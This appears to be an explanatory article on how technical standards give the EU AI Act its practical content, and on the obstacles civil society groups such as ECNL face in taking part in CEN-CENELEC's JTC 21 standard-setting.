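# Marlena Wisniak and ECNL on civil society participation in AI standard-setting

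## How technical standards give the AI Act its practical content

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. It bans a short list of uses. Most of its obligations concern high-risk systems, which must meet requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality and human oversight before companies may sell them in the EU. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples of high-risk systems, including software that scores exams, sorts job applications or helps decide who gets a loan.

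The Act states these requirements in broad terms. A provider (the company or public body that develops a system and puts it on the market) must identify the system's foreseeable risks and take appropriate measures against them. The Act gives little detail on how much testing is enough or what a human overseer must be able to see and stop. Technical standards are supposed to fill in that detail, and private standards organisations write them. This raises the question of who decides what the Act's requirements mean in practice, and whether anyone who speaks for the people affected has a part in it.

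Marlena Wisniak is a human rights lawyer at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a non-profit concerned with civic freedoms and the human rights effects of technology. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, lists her as ECNL's Senior Legal Manager, in charge of its policy and advocacy on AI and emerging technologies. She was previously a lawyer at Twitter, where she was responsible for content governance, and led work with civil society and academics at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together technology companies and outside groups. Much of ECNL's writing on standards appears under her colleagues' names. *Towards an AI Act that serves people and society* (Iwańska, Skoric and colleagues, 2024) devotes a chapter to the subject. Its five authors all work at ECNL, but Wisniak is not one of them, so quoting the chapter's arguments as hers would be a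 mistake.

### From the legal requirement to a draft

Since 1985, EU legislators have written "essential requirements" for products and left the technical detail to European standards. A manufacturer whose product complies puts the CE mark on it. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, point out that nobody had used this method to attest compliance with fundamental rights before the AI Act.

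A harmonised standard begins with a request from the European Commission. In May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, to write the standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated on 21 October 2026, the Commission replaced the request in June 2025 with one fitted to the Act's final text and moved the deadline to August 2025, which the two organisations also missed.

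The table lists the request's ten subjects, as given by Iwańska and colleagues, with the standard for each and its stage in February 2026. Most of the stages come from the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which provides the newsletter's secretariat. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

| Subject | Standard | Stage in February 2026 |
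| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk management systems | prEN 18228 | With the Commission, before public enquiry |
| Governance and quality of datasets, including bias | prEN 18284 and prEN 18283 | In revision, due at the Commission by 15 June |
| Record-keeping through logs | prEN ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1 | The first in public enquiry, the second with the Commission |
| Transparency towards deployers (the organisations that use a system) | prEN 18229-1 | With the Commission, before public enquiry |
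| Human oversight | prEN 18229-1 | With the Commission, before public enquiry |
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-2 | About to go to the Commission |
| Robustness | prEN 18229-2 | About to go to the Commission |
| Cybersecurity | Working Group 5 | In development |
| Quality management systems | prEN 18286 | Failed its enquiry vote |
| Conformity assessment | Working Group 2 | In development |

None of the ten standards is specifically about fundamental rights. Gornet and Maxwell note that trustworthiness is a theme for every standard in the 2023 request. Iwańska and colleagues think all ten bear on fundamental rights, and expect the standards on risk management, data governance, human oversight and conformity assessment to matter most.

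JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. National standards bodies (each country's member of CEN or CENELEC) appoint experts to its working groups, and ECNL says most of those experts work for companies. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven Commission officials had registered with JTC 21 as observers and counsellors, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises how the Act takes effect. They explain the law and comment on drafts, but they have no vote and write none of the text. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed every existing draft and found problems with how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one covered.

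### Enquiry, vote and assessment

So far one standard, EN 18286, has completed the whole process. It sets requirements for a provider's quality management system, meaning the internal procedures the provider uses to keep its AI systems in line with the Act.

A working group's finished draft goes to public enquiry, where anyone with an interest can comment and the national standards bodies vote. The enquiry on EN 18286 opened on 30 October 2025, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for *prEN 18286*, and closed at the end of January 2026. The draft failed the vote, falling short on both the number of national members in favour and the share of the population they represent, as ETUC reported. It also drew 1,288 comments. The project editor proposed an answer to each, and the working group scheduled five days in London in March for requests to reconsider those answers. The revised text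 later won approval, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), and CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation.

At this point the document is a European standard but has no special legal status. The Commission still has to assess it, using its own staff from the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre for AI Act standards, though in other fields it may hire outside consultants. According to the Commission's reply, the assessors work from a checklist they share with CEN-CENELEC. A standard must agree with EU legislation and not reinterpret it. Its wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible.

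If the standard passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it (its number and title, but not its text) in the EU's Official Journal, and it becomes a harmonised standard. The European Parliament or a member state can object afterwards, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

The Commission writes the request for a standard, advises during the drafting and can refuse the result. But by its own account, it may not interfere with the technical substance as long as the standard follows the proper procedure and meets the essential requirements. The committee therefore chooses between technical options that would each satisfy the law.

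### What the presumption of conformity changes

Once a standard is published in the Official Journal, a system built to it gains a presumption of conformity, which means the law treats the system as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise.

Without a harmonised standard, a company that sells software for sorting job applications has to work out for itself what adequate data governance looks like and justify its answer against the text of the Act. If a standard exists, the company can follow it and document that it did. Gornet and Maxwell add that providers of certain high-risk systems can check their own compliance instead of undergoing an assessment by an outside body, provided they apply harmonised standards. A company can still ignore the standard and prove compliance some other way, but Gornet and Maxwell consider that freedom mostly theoretical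 because the alternative costs more and takes longer. They call the use of harmonised standards quasi-obligatory for firms that want to stay competitive.

Standards can make work harder for a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. According to Iwańska and colleagues, once a provider has applied the standard, the burden of proof is on the authority to show that the provider broke the law. Suppose the standard on bias asked for a weak test and the job-application software passed it. The authority could still act, but it would have to argue that meeting a standard the Commission had approved was not enough.

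In its 2025 request, the European Commission limits the presumption of conformity to the requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof". For example, a company that follows a standard that covers only logging is not presumed to meet the requirements on human oversight.

### The international route

Some of this text originates outside Europe. CEN has an agreement with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and CENELEC has one with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), to avoid duplicating work. CEN and CENELEC can adopt an international standard as a European one. When Gornet and Maxwell wrote, about 33% of CEN's publications came from ISO and 73% of CENELEC's from IEC. For harmonised standards, an existing ISO or IEC text takes precedence unless it cannot satisfy the Commission's request. A choice made in a global committee can therefore have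 legal effect in the EU.

The Commission judged ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard that ISO and IEC published in 2023, unsuitable for the Act's article on quality management because its concept of risk and its overall objective differed too much from the Act's. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, while ISO's management standards usually define it as the effect of uncertainty. JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 instead. For logging, by contrast, ISO and IEC led the work on ISO/IEC 24970 with JTC 21 in parallel, and ETUC expects the standard to support at least part of the Act's article on record-keeping if the Commission approves it.

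### Two court rulings

The legal status of these standards was unclear for a long time because private bodies write them. The EU's Court of Justice has partly settled the question in two cases, neither of them about AI.

In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a dispute between an Irish builder and a supplier of stone aggregate, the Court held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law because of its legal effects, and it relied on the Commission's "detailed monitoring" of the standards organisations. It did not decide how much monitoring is enough, whether a court can annul a standard as it can other EU acts, or whether the drafting of standards must meet the tests of openness that apply to law-making. Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation, told the Ombudsman in 2025 that drafting must meet them. The Commission accepts that it must monitor the process and check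 the result, but holds that standardisation is a private activity that runs on consensus.

In *Public.Resource.Org*, two non-profits had asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards, which standards bodies normally sell. On 5 March 2024 the Court ruled that an overriding public interest justified disclosure, since people must be able to read the law. It did not decide whether copyright can protect a harmonised standard. Iwańska and colleagues read the judgment as requiring free public access to all harmonised standards. Standards are still sold, however. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for EN 18286, *Artificial intelligence*, lists the standard as a paid download.

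For civil society, the larger gap is access to drafts. Iwańska and colleagues thought it unclear whether the ruling covers them, but the Commission is sure it does not. A draft has no legal effect until its reference appears in the Official Journal, so the Commission does not yet consider it law. The Commission also argues that disclosing drafts or minutes would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. If the Commission is right, the public gains the right to read a standard when it is hardest to change. The public enquiry partly offsets this by opening a near-final draft to comment. The dispute is still live, as the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* dates from 27 November 2026.

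### Where things stand in December 2026

The Commission published the reference to EN 18286 in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, as Digital Policy Alert records. It is the first harmonised standard under the AI Act and, as of the European Parliament's update a week later, the only one. It mainly supports Article 17, on quality management. The standards on the other nine subjects were still in development, including all those on how providers should assess risks to people, test their data for bias or arrange human oversight.

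The delay has led to changes in the law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, amended the Act on 8 July 2026, and its recitals cite the late standards as one reason compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). High-risk systems in areas the Act lists, such as employment and education, must now comply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than the original date. For AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery, the date is 2 August 2028, a year later than before.

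That may still be tight. EN 18286 took almost a year to go from the opening of its enquiry to the Official Journal, partly because of a failed vote. A draft that entered enquiry in early December 2026 and moved at the same pace would become a harmonised standard about two weeks before the first deadline. The procedure could also change in the meantime. In October 2026 the Commission proposed reforms that would make the whole standardisation system faster and give smaller companies more representation, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026).

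## Why ECNL objects to standards bodies deciding fundamental-rights questions

ECNL's objection takes up only a few sentences of its 2024 report. Iwańska and colleagues argue that fundamental rights are too complex to translate easily into technical specifications, and that CEN-CENELEC lacks the expertise to do it. Yet under the presumption of conformity, enforcement starts from the standard even if the committee got a rights question wrong, and an authority that disagrees must prove its case.

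ECNL's argument mixes two objections, that standards committees lack human rights expertise and that a technical specification cannot settle a rights question. Adding human rights lawyers would help with the first, but if the second is right, it matters much less who sits on the committee. ECNL's practical advice mostly addresses the first. ECNL tells civil society to use the existing routes into the process, which it calls imperfect, and then to review the finished standards and press the Commission to reject bad ones.

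In *The role of standards and standardisation processes*, EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, asked legislators to limit harmonised standards to technical performance, documentation and procedure. It did not want standards to interpret fundamental rights, and gave bias as its example. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) found that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret human rights law. But the line EDRi wants is hard to draw. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the European consumer organisations ANEC and BEUC, calls the border between what legislation must settle and what standards bodies can settle "blurred".

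ECNL barely explains why it ranks four of the ten requested subjects above the rest. It notes that risk management includes risks to fundamental rights and that dataset quality includes removing bias, so the link to rights is plain for those two. It gives no reason for human oversight, though an overseer who can see and reverse a wrong decision obviously protects the person affected. Gornet and Maxwell offer a reason for conformity assessment, namely that many providers will assess their own systems, and that the accreditation of outside assessors attests to their technical competence and impartiality but not to any knowledge of fundamental rights.

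### A welfare fraud score as an illustration

Iwańska and colleagues give the example of a company that sells a welfare risk-assessment system to several municipalities. Suppose this system flags benefit claimants for possible fraud, and that it wrongly flags 5% of honest claimants in group A and 10% in group B but catches half of the fraud in each group. These figures are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
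| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest claimants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Honest claimants flagged | 50 (5%) | 100 (10%) |
| Fraudulent claimants | 20 | 40 |
| Fraudulent claimants flagged | 10 | 20 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 10 of 60 (17%) | 20 of 120 (17%) |

A standard could define a wrong flag, set a minimum sample for testing, and require the company to record the results for each group separately. Separate results matter because an average can hide the gap between groups. Gornet and Maxwell describe this problem in measures of facial recognition, where a system that fails one group badly can score the same as one that performs evenly. The two wrong-flag rates in the table average 7.5%, the same as if the system had wrongly flagged 7.5% of each group.

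Choosing the measure is harder. An honest person in group B is twice as likely to be flagged as an honest person in group A, but one in six flags is correct in both groups, and a caseworker may care more about that. The company cannot simply equalize both measures, because fraud is more common in group B in these figures. If it cut wrong flags in group B to 5% of honest people and still caught half the fraud, 20 of 70 flags there would be correct, or 29%, against 17% in group A.

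Gornet and Maxwell point out that many definitions of fairness cannot be met at once. Their example is COMPAS, software used in the United States to predict reoffending. Critics accused it of penalising African Americans under one measure of fairness, but it satisfied another.

Even if everyone agreed on the measure, someone would still have to decide whether the gap is lawful. Under EU discrimination law, a neutral practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is generally unlawful unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Whether a system passes that test depends on facts that a standards committee doesn't have, such as who belongs to group B and what happens after a flag. Two municipalities could buy the same system with the same gap, and one that stops payments the same day would do much more harm than one that asks a caseworker to read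 the file.

Gornet and Maxwell therefore think standards should not specify which definition of fairness suits a given use, how much unfairness is tolerable, or how to trade fairness against performance. A provider following a risk management standard would still have to evaluate the remaining risk itself, and regulators and judges would decide whether the result was acceptable.

If a standard did set a limit, and allowed a wrong-flag rate in one group of up to twice the rate in another, the system would just pass, which is the outcome ECNL fears. A claimant could still sue under discrimination law, since the presumption would cover only the AI Act. ECNL expects litigants to rely on other laws because the Act offers so little redress. Anyone can report a breach to the market surveillance authority, but the authority does not have to issue a decision.

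Nobody knows yet whether the bias standard will contain such a limit. JTC 21 has approved a document on data quality and a technical specification on unwanted bias, but the article *Standardised bias?* points out that neither is a standard.

### How rights differ from product safety

Gornet and Maxwell conclude that technical standards cannot certify compliance with fundamental rights, because violations depend too much on context and need a court to establish them. A product safety standard can name the materials, describe the test and set a pass mark, such as a level of fire resistance. But AI systems respond differently depending on the situation and their training data, so a test result from one setting may not hold in another. A pass mark for fairness would also amount to a permitted level of discrimination, which they consider legally unacceptable.

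The contrast is slightly overstated, because a fire rating also depends on a judgement about how much danger people should have to accept, and standards committees have made such judgements for decades. But a fire door performs much the same in any building, while the lawfulness of the fraud score can change from one municipality to the next. That difference supports ECNL's claim about translation, at least for standards that set a threshold.

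The objection is weaker against standards that only require providers to measure and disclose. Gornet and Maxwell favour such standards because these would give regulators and judges comparable figures. But they expect drafters to set thresholds anyway, because a harmonised standard exists to show compliance.

In *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence*, Ho-Dac (2023) argues that standards for high-risk AI cannot leave out rights altogether, because the dangers they are meant to reduce are largely dangers to rights. She also thinks engineers could learn from standards what fundamental rights require of their work. Ho-Dac, a law professor and volunteer member of France's AI standards committee, accepts that some criticisms of the standard-setting process are valid, and she agrees with ECNL that the people writing the standards need expertise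 in rights.

### Giving contested questions to the Commission

Karen Yeung, a professor of law, ethics and informatics, and Patricia Shaw, who runs the consultancy Beyond Reach, proposed in 2025 to divide the work. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* summarises their report. They think the existing process works well for making products compatible and for setting minimum levels of health and safety protection. But they say that for AI, it lacks public scrutiny, accountability and opportunities to take part, which lets well-resourced companies shape standards to suit themselves.

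Under their "twin track" plan, the European standards organisations would keep the compatibility and basic safety work. The Commission would take charge where the interests of the people affected conflict directly with the provider's, or where protecting those people is politically contested. It would do so through common specifications, technical rules that the AI Act already lets it adopt where harmonised standards do not sufficiently address fundamental rights.

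Under this plan, the Commission would clearly handle the fraud score. Other cases are harder to sort, since a standard on human oversight might protect a factory worker's fingers in one product and a claimant's income in another. Yeung and Shaw call for more work on the criteria and the procedure.

Their plan would put a public institution in charge but would not by itself make the drafting more open. *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from the National Board of Trade Sweden, describes the procedures for writing these specifications as unclear and calls for safeguards on their use. For harmonised standards, by contrast, the Commission must consult stakeholders on its standardisation request and get member states' approval before drafting starts.

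### The case for private standards

Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, defend private standard-setting as the best of the imperfect options. They compare it with government regulation as it works in practice, and think critics too often compare it with an ideal that no institution could meet.

Expertise is central to their case. They report that people with new AI doctorates can earn up to $800,000 in the private sector, which few regulators could match, and a handful of generalists would not cover every use of AI anyway. They also expect private bodies to adapt faster. EU officials drafted the AI Act assuming that each system would serve a particular use, and legislators had to rework the text after ChatGPT appeared. Private standards can also apply across borders, so a company could build one system for many markets.

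This is a good answer to anyone who wants governments to write all the technical detail themselves. It is a weaker answer to ECNL, because Mueller and Yoo describe expertise in building and testing AI systems, while ECNL says the committees lack expertise in fundamental rights. Mueller and Yoo concede that a benchmark for bias involves a value judgement about how much risk of discrimination is acceptable. They want civil society in the process partly for that reason, and suggest requiring consensus within each group of participants. They note that under the usual definition of consensus, a committee could in theory declare it even if most of its civil society members objected.

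Mueller and Yoo's model does not fit the EU very well either. It assumes voluntary standards that compete for users, as when Wi-Fi beat Bluetooth for connecting devices to local networks. They warn that flaws in government specifications are harmful because companies have to adopt them anyway. Much of that warning also applies to harmonised standards, since companies can rarely ignore them in practice. The speed advantage has not appeared at JTC 21, where CEN and CENELEC missed both deadlines. An international standard may also have global reach but not fit EU law, as the Commission found with ISO/IEC 42001.

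Their comparison raises a problem for Yeung and Shaw, because companies with money and staff also influence public rule-making. Mueller and Yoo cite a study that found industry groups had 170 times more informal communications with the US Environmental Protection Agency than public interest groups did. If the Commission took over the drafting, companies would lobby it instead.

### How much control the Commission keeps

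ECNL's objection would be much weaker if the Commission firmly controlled what the committees produce. Hennessy and Mügge (2026), political scientists at the University of Amsterdam, find in *European standardization in flux* that it has more control than critics tend to assume. They list powers ranging from legal rules to informal persuasion. The Commission can refuse a finished standard, negotiates the content of its request before issuing it, and partly funds the standards organisations. Since 2022, EU law has also allowed only national standards bodies to take decisions on standards the Commission has requested. The Commission had worried that multinationals held too many votes, especially at ETSI, the third European standards organisation.

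The Commission normally stays out of the drafting once the standards bodies accept its request, but it told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was involved "much more than usual" in the AI standards. Hennessy and Mügge conclude that officials have actively joined working-group discussions, especially on difficult rights questions.

Their evidence for that conclusion is thin and comes mainly from the Commission's statement, interviews with two JTC 21 members and Corporate Europe Observatory's reporting. All ten research interviews were off the record, and their own summary table lists intervention at committee level as "not observed". It is safer to say that officials watch the drafting closely and object when a text departs from the Act.

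The European Commission (2025) also responded to the criticism about expertise in a January 2025 reply to Corporate Europe Observatory, writing that civil society experts, especially in law and fundamental rights, were "clearly more numerous than for other safety regulations". It had no official figures to support this. The comparison is also weak evidence of sufficient expertise, since a committee on lifts or toys has little need for human rights lawyers.

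Close supervision answers the worry that private bodies are deciding these questions unchecked, but it does not make the committees competent to decide them. Hennessy and Mügge agree with ECNL that they lack this competence, writing that how much bias is acceptable is an ethical question beyond standards bodies' technical expertise. They also warn that heavier interference could damage the legitimacy of European standardisation.

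The Commission's power also doesn't extend to technical choices that satisfy the law, and it can be hard to tell which choices do. Suppose the bias standard required the fraud-score company to report only the share of flags that prove correct. By that measure, the system would show no gap between the two groups, and the Commission would have to decide whether the choice of measure was a technical one it must accept or a failure to meet the Act.

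## What keeps civil society out of standards committees

ECNL names three obstacles to civil society's work on standards: a lack of time and resources, a lack of technical expertise, and the dominance of large technology companies. Iwańska and colleagues list them in one sentence and don't explain how they hinder participation. Other sources do, and they also describe obstacles that ECNL doesn't list, including membership fees, confidentiality rules and the lack of a vote.

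The fullest account is the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2023 study, which drew on seven interviews from spring 2022 and an online workshop that June. Only three of the seven interviewees represented consumers or workers, and fewer than half of the workshop's 25 participants answered the polls. JTC 21 had only just started work, and most of the experts the institute approached declined to talk. The study helps explain how an obstacle works, but it can't show how many organisations face it.

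### Finding out and getting in

In autumn 2024, more than three years after JTC 21 was set up, its chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, published an overview of several dozen projects. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (January 2025) reports that he called this "highly unusual" for a standards committee. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that by February 2025 the committee also had a public website with the status of its projects and information on who could join. The original deadline for the standards was then about two months away.

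Even groups that follow AI policy closely may not take an interest. Chiara Giovannini of the consumer organisation ANEC told the Ada Lovelace Institute that she had asked a coalition of fifteen such groups how to reword vague requirements in the Act and received no feedback.

Civil society groups usually join JTC 21's work through a national standards body, which runs a "mirror committee" to follow that work and settle the country's position. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) recommends this route to anyone who wants to see the minutes or the list of participants. Help with joining varies by country. In the European Commission's *NSBs peer-review (including SMEs and civil society inclusiveness)* (2024), eight of 14 member states said they had no office or contact person to help small firms, societal groups or academics take part. One expert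 from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months just to get access to documents.

Groups can also take part directly at the European level, as liaison organisations or stakeholder organisations. A liaison organisation must have member organisations in at least four of CEN-CENELEC's member countries. Fewer than a quarter of the groups the Ada Lovelace Institute surveyed at its workshop could meet that condition. A stakeholder organisation needs mandates from organisations in at least two-thirds of EU member states, which none of the groups had. EU law recognises one stakeholder organisation each for consumers (ANEC), workers (ETUC), the environment (ECOS) and small firms (SBS). It has no category for human rights, so a human rights network could not qualify however many countries it covered.

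Access has improved somewhat since then. In 2022 the institute's interviewees could name only one liaison organisation in JTC 21, ForHumanity, which specialises in auditing AI systems. At the committee's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen, ETUC also recorded the 5Rights Foundation, which works on children's rights online, and Equinet, a network of equality bodies. Others, such as SaferAI, came as members of national delegations.

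### Fees and working hours

National standards bodies charge membership fees, and experts typically pay for their own travel and hotels. These costs matter little to a multinational. For everyone else, time is probably a bigger obstacle than money. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, groups outside JTC 21 mentioned time more often than any other barrier, and none was certain it could spare enough.

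Philippe Saint-Aubin, who worked on JTC 21's standards for ETUC, told the institute that each standard takes two to ten hours a month. The work lasts two to five years, and AI standards tend towards five. At two to ten hours each, following all nine documents that JTC 21 is preparing for the Commission would take 18 to 90 hours a month, not counting travel. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC said that combining members' feedback with active participation in meetings is a full-time job.

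Civil society representatives also have to attend continuously. They told the institute that missing meetings made them less credible to the other experts. Some of ANEC's national counterparts missed so many that they lost their good standing under their standards body's rules, and the body then disregarded their contributions.

Gornet's doctoral thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (2025), found a similar divide among JTC 21's experts. Those from large companies tend to work in teams, while academics and civil society experts struggle to find the time and money and often become frustrated. Gornet and Hélène Herman conducted the interviews for the thesis together. In *A peek into European standards making for AI* (2024), they report interviewing 16 experts and attending committee meetings. Experts from different backgrounds agreed that the process was hard to understand and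 that AI standards work lacked experts in general. All 16 already worked on standards, so the interviews cannot explain why other groups stay out.

EU money covers part of the cost. Each year, on average, ANEC receives €1.37 million in operating grants for its standards work in all fields, ECOS €833,000 and ETUC €366,000, while SBS receives €1.65 million for specific projects. The European Commission says that EU funding offsets most of these organisations' costs, which may be true of the work they do but doesn't count the work they turn down for lack of staff. A bigger grant doesn't guarantee a bigger role in AI standards. ECOS receives more than twice as much as ETUC, yet the Commission describes it as mostly monitoring the AI standards, while ETUC takes part in several working groups. Groups outside the four categories must compete for other funds, such as StandICT, an EU programme that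 pays individual experts to participate.

### Reading drafts under confidentiality rules

Under CEN and CENELEC's rules, working documents should stay within the bodies cooperating in their work, so an expert who joins a working group can see its drafts but may not share them freely. A small organisation with one delegate therefore can't simply send a draft to an outside statistician to ask whether its test for bias makes sense, while a large company can put both a delegate and a statistician on the committee.

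ETUC has partly got round this by circulating information and documents to its own standards committee of trade unionists. Mary Towers of Britain's Trades Union Congress told the Ada Lovelace Institute that the arrangement let her comment when she had time. She still found the jargon "a real barrier", which supports ECNL's point about technical expertise.

The code of conduct also restricts what participants may reveal about each other. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes it as a ban on disclosing anyone's identity or affiliation. The fuller text that the European Commission gave the European Ombudsman bans disclosure only if the information isn't in the official minutes and the person concerned hasn't consented. But the minutes aren't public. A participant from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the rules prevented any discussion of who sat on the committee.

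Public enquiry lets outsiders comment on a draft, but ETUC warns that a country's comment period may close before the European deadline. The national standards body also decides whether to forward an outsider's comment to the committee.

### How many seats civil society has

Corporate Europe Observatory tried to find out who sits on JTC 21 by searching LinkedIn for people who mentioned it and adding others from posts and conference biographies. It found 143 people.

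| Affiliation | People | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55% of the members listed by Corporate Europe Observatory, which acknowledges that the list is incomplete and that it could not confirm every membership. Some groups may report their membership more often than others, though the organisation sees no reason to think so. A consultant who sells advice on the AI Act, for example, has more reason to advertise a seat on the committee than a trade union official does.

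The European Commission replied in January 2025 that JTC 21 had more than 200 registered experts. If there were exactly 200, and the count classified its 143 people correctly, companies and consultancies would hold between 39% and 68% of the seats, depending on who the other 57 were. The Commission did not dispute that industry had the majority, calling this a "functional feature" of standards, which are highly technical and need industry's input.

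The European Commission's position had shifted by February 2026. It told the Ombudsman that, according to an internal JTC 21 questionnaire, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. The Commission gave no response rate and no separate figure for civil society. It also didn't define "independents", which could include some of the people Corporate Europe Observatory counted as consultants. Even if the Commission is right, civil society could still hold 9% of the seats.

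The imbalance may be greater in the national mirror committees. Corporate Europe Observatory found that civil society accounted for 4% of France's AI committee and two of the 89 members of Britain's. Industry made up more than half of both committees. A multinational can also join the standards body of every country where it has a branch. One anonymous expert recalled a meeting where people from seven countries made nearly the same point, and said they later turned out to have the same manager. Consultants don't have to declare their clients, and JTC 21's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. Other members may therefore mistake one company's position for broad agreement.

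Committees also have fewer active contributors than members. An officer on one national committee said about twenty people followed its work and at most five wrote the standards. This could help a determined civil society expert, because someone who brings usable text has more influence than the size of the membership suggests. But it helps companies more, because they can pay someone to write the text.

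### Taking part without a vote

Stakeholder organisations have more rights than ordinary observers. They can attend meetings, comment on drafts and appeal against decisions, and the Commission consults them before it requests a standard. SBS also chairs the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness.

Civil society groups cannot vote on the standards. Only national standards bodies can, and Giovannini told the Ada Lovelace Institute that company representatives almost always speak for those bodies. A consumer group may have a vote inside its national body, but a larger industry bloc usually outvotes it. ANEC can appeal, but it does so less often than it would like because appeals take so much work.

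Giovannini gave an example from a European standard for lifts. The drafters, mostly from five large manufacturers, chose a colour contrast for the buttons that was too low for people with poor sight. Consumer representatives were unable to fix the problem in committee. The Commission later refused to publish the reference to the standard because it failed accessibility requirements.

Other evidence of weak influence is less convincing. ETUC commented on a 60-page standard and found its suggestions in a single footnote. ANEC worked on another for six years and changed one line. But David Filip, who worked on standards for Huawei, said even industry experts were lucky to get one to three lines into a final text. The number of lines is also a poor measure of their importance, since one line could set the threshold for bias.

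### Faster drafting from October 2025

In October 2025 the board that oversees CEN and CENELEC's standards work approved exceptional measures to speed up the late AI standards. A draft that wins its enquiry vote can now be published without a separate formal vote. The board also asked JTC 21 to set up small drafting groups to finish the six most delayed drafts, with members chosen from "already active experts". ETUC reported that the full working groups would then receive the texts for information and final comments.

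The drafting groups matter more to civil society than the missing vote. An organisation that had spent nine months getting access, or had followed a draft without speaking much, was unlikely to count as already active, so it would not see the text again until most of the choices had been made. ANEC and ETUC had experienced people who could have joined the groups, but ETUC's account doesn't list the groups' members. According to ETUC, some JTC 21 experts objected, and the chair prepared a plan to address their concerns.

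Dropping the formal vote removes a last chance to persuade national bodies to reject a text after the enquiry comments are resolved. EN 18286 could not skip the formal vote after its enquiry vote failed. In November, according to ETUC, the committee also set strict time limits for resolving comments. Short deadlines are hardest on organisations whose only expert has other work to do.

The delays were a real problem, and Commission officials blamed them mainly on a shortage of technical expertise. Relying on the people already taking part was a quick way to address that shortage, but it did not bring in the missing expertise on rights.

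### Participation at ISO, IEC and ITU

Civil society has even less access to the global committees that write some of the text JTC 21 adopts. Europe's stakeholder organisations have no automatic right to join ISO or IEC, and taking part would roughly double their work, according to Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC. None of the contributors to ETUC's newsletter could attend the October 2025 meeting of the ISO/IEC committee on AI in Sydney, so they relied on the meeting documents.

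Figures on membership are scarce. Corporate Europe Observatory cites a 2004 study in which non-governmental organisations made up 3% of participants in ISO's work, but the study is too old to describe an AI committee. The standards projects themselves provide better evidence. More than a third of the standards under development at JTC 21 closely resembled ISO/IEC texts, and of the seven ISO/IEC standards with a named editor, six had an editor from a company.

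*Generative AI and international standardization* explains that ISO and IEC committee officers have a duty to approach unrepresented groups and involve them in the work. It also acknowledges that people from academia and civil society often have to fit standards work around other jobs and struggle to find money for travel. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2025), the two organizations' joint committee on information technology, has published a paper on how national bodies try to involve consumer groups.

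Governments represent their countries at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. A civil society organisation can sometimes take part by joining its country's delegation. At the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual UN meeting, in October 2023, Jessamine Pacis of the Philippine organisation FMA explained that this depends on the government's interest, which can disappear when officials change.

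ECNL organised the 2023 IGF session *WS #460 Internet standards and human rights* with Global Partners Digital, the UN human rights office and the European Commission. The session's page lists Marlena Wisniak as online moderator. The IGF transcript, made from live captions, records no words from her, so the session shows her involvement in the subject but not her views. Her ECNL colleague Vanja Skoric was the rapporteur. The session officially concluded that structural problems still kept human rights groups and technical experts apart, and that governments and international organisations were becoming more aware of this.

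At the session, Peggy Hicks of the UN human rights office presented the office's 2023 report on technical standards for new technologies. The report found that outsiders had trouble getting working documents, proposals and minutes, and that civil society lacked money, staff and technical knowledge. Hicks added that large companies often dominate because they can afford to take part. She wanted standards bodies to remove their barriers and funders to pay for participation, because access alone would not be enough. These findings closely match the European evidence, although the report covers many kinds of standards body and Hicks warned against applying one solution to all of them.

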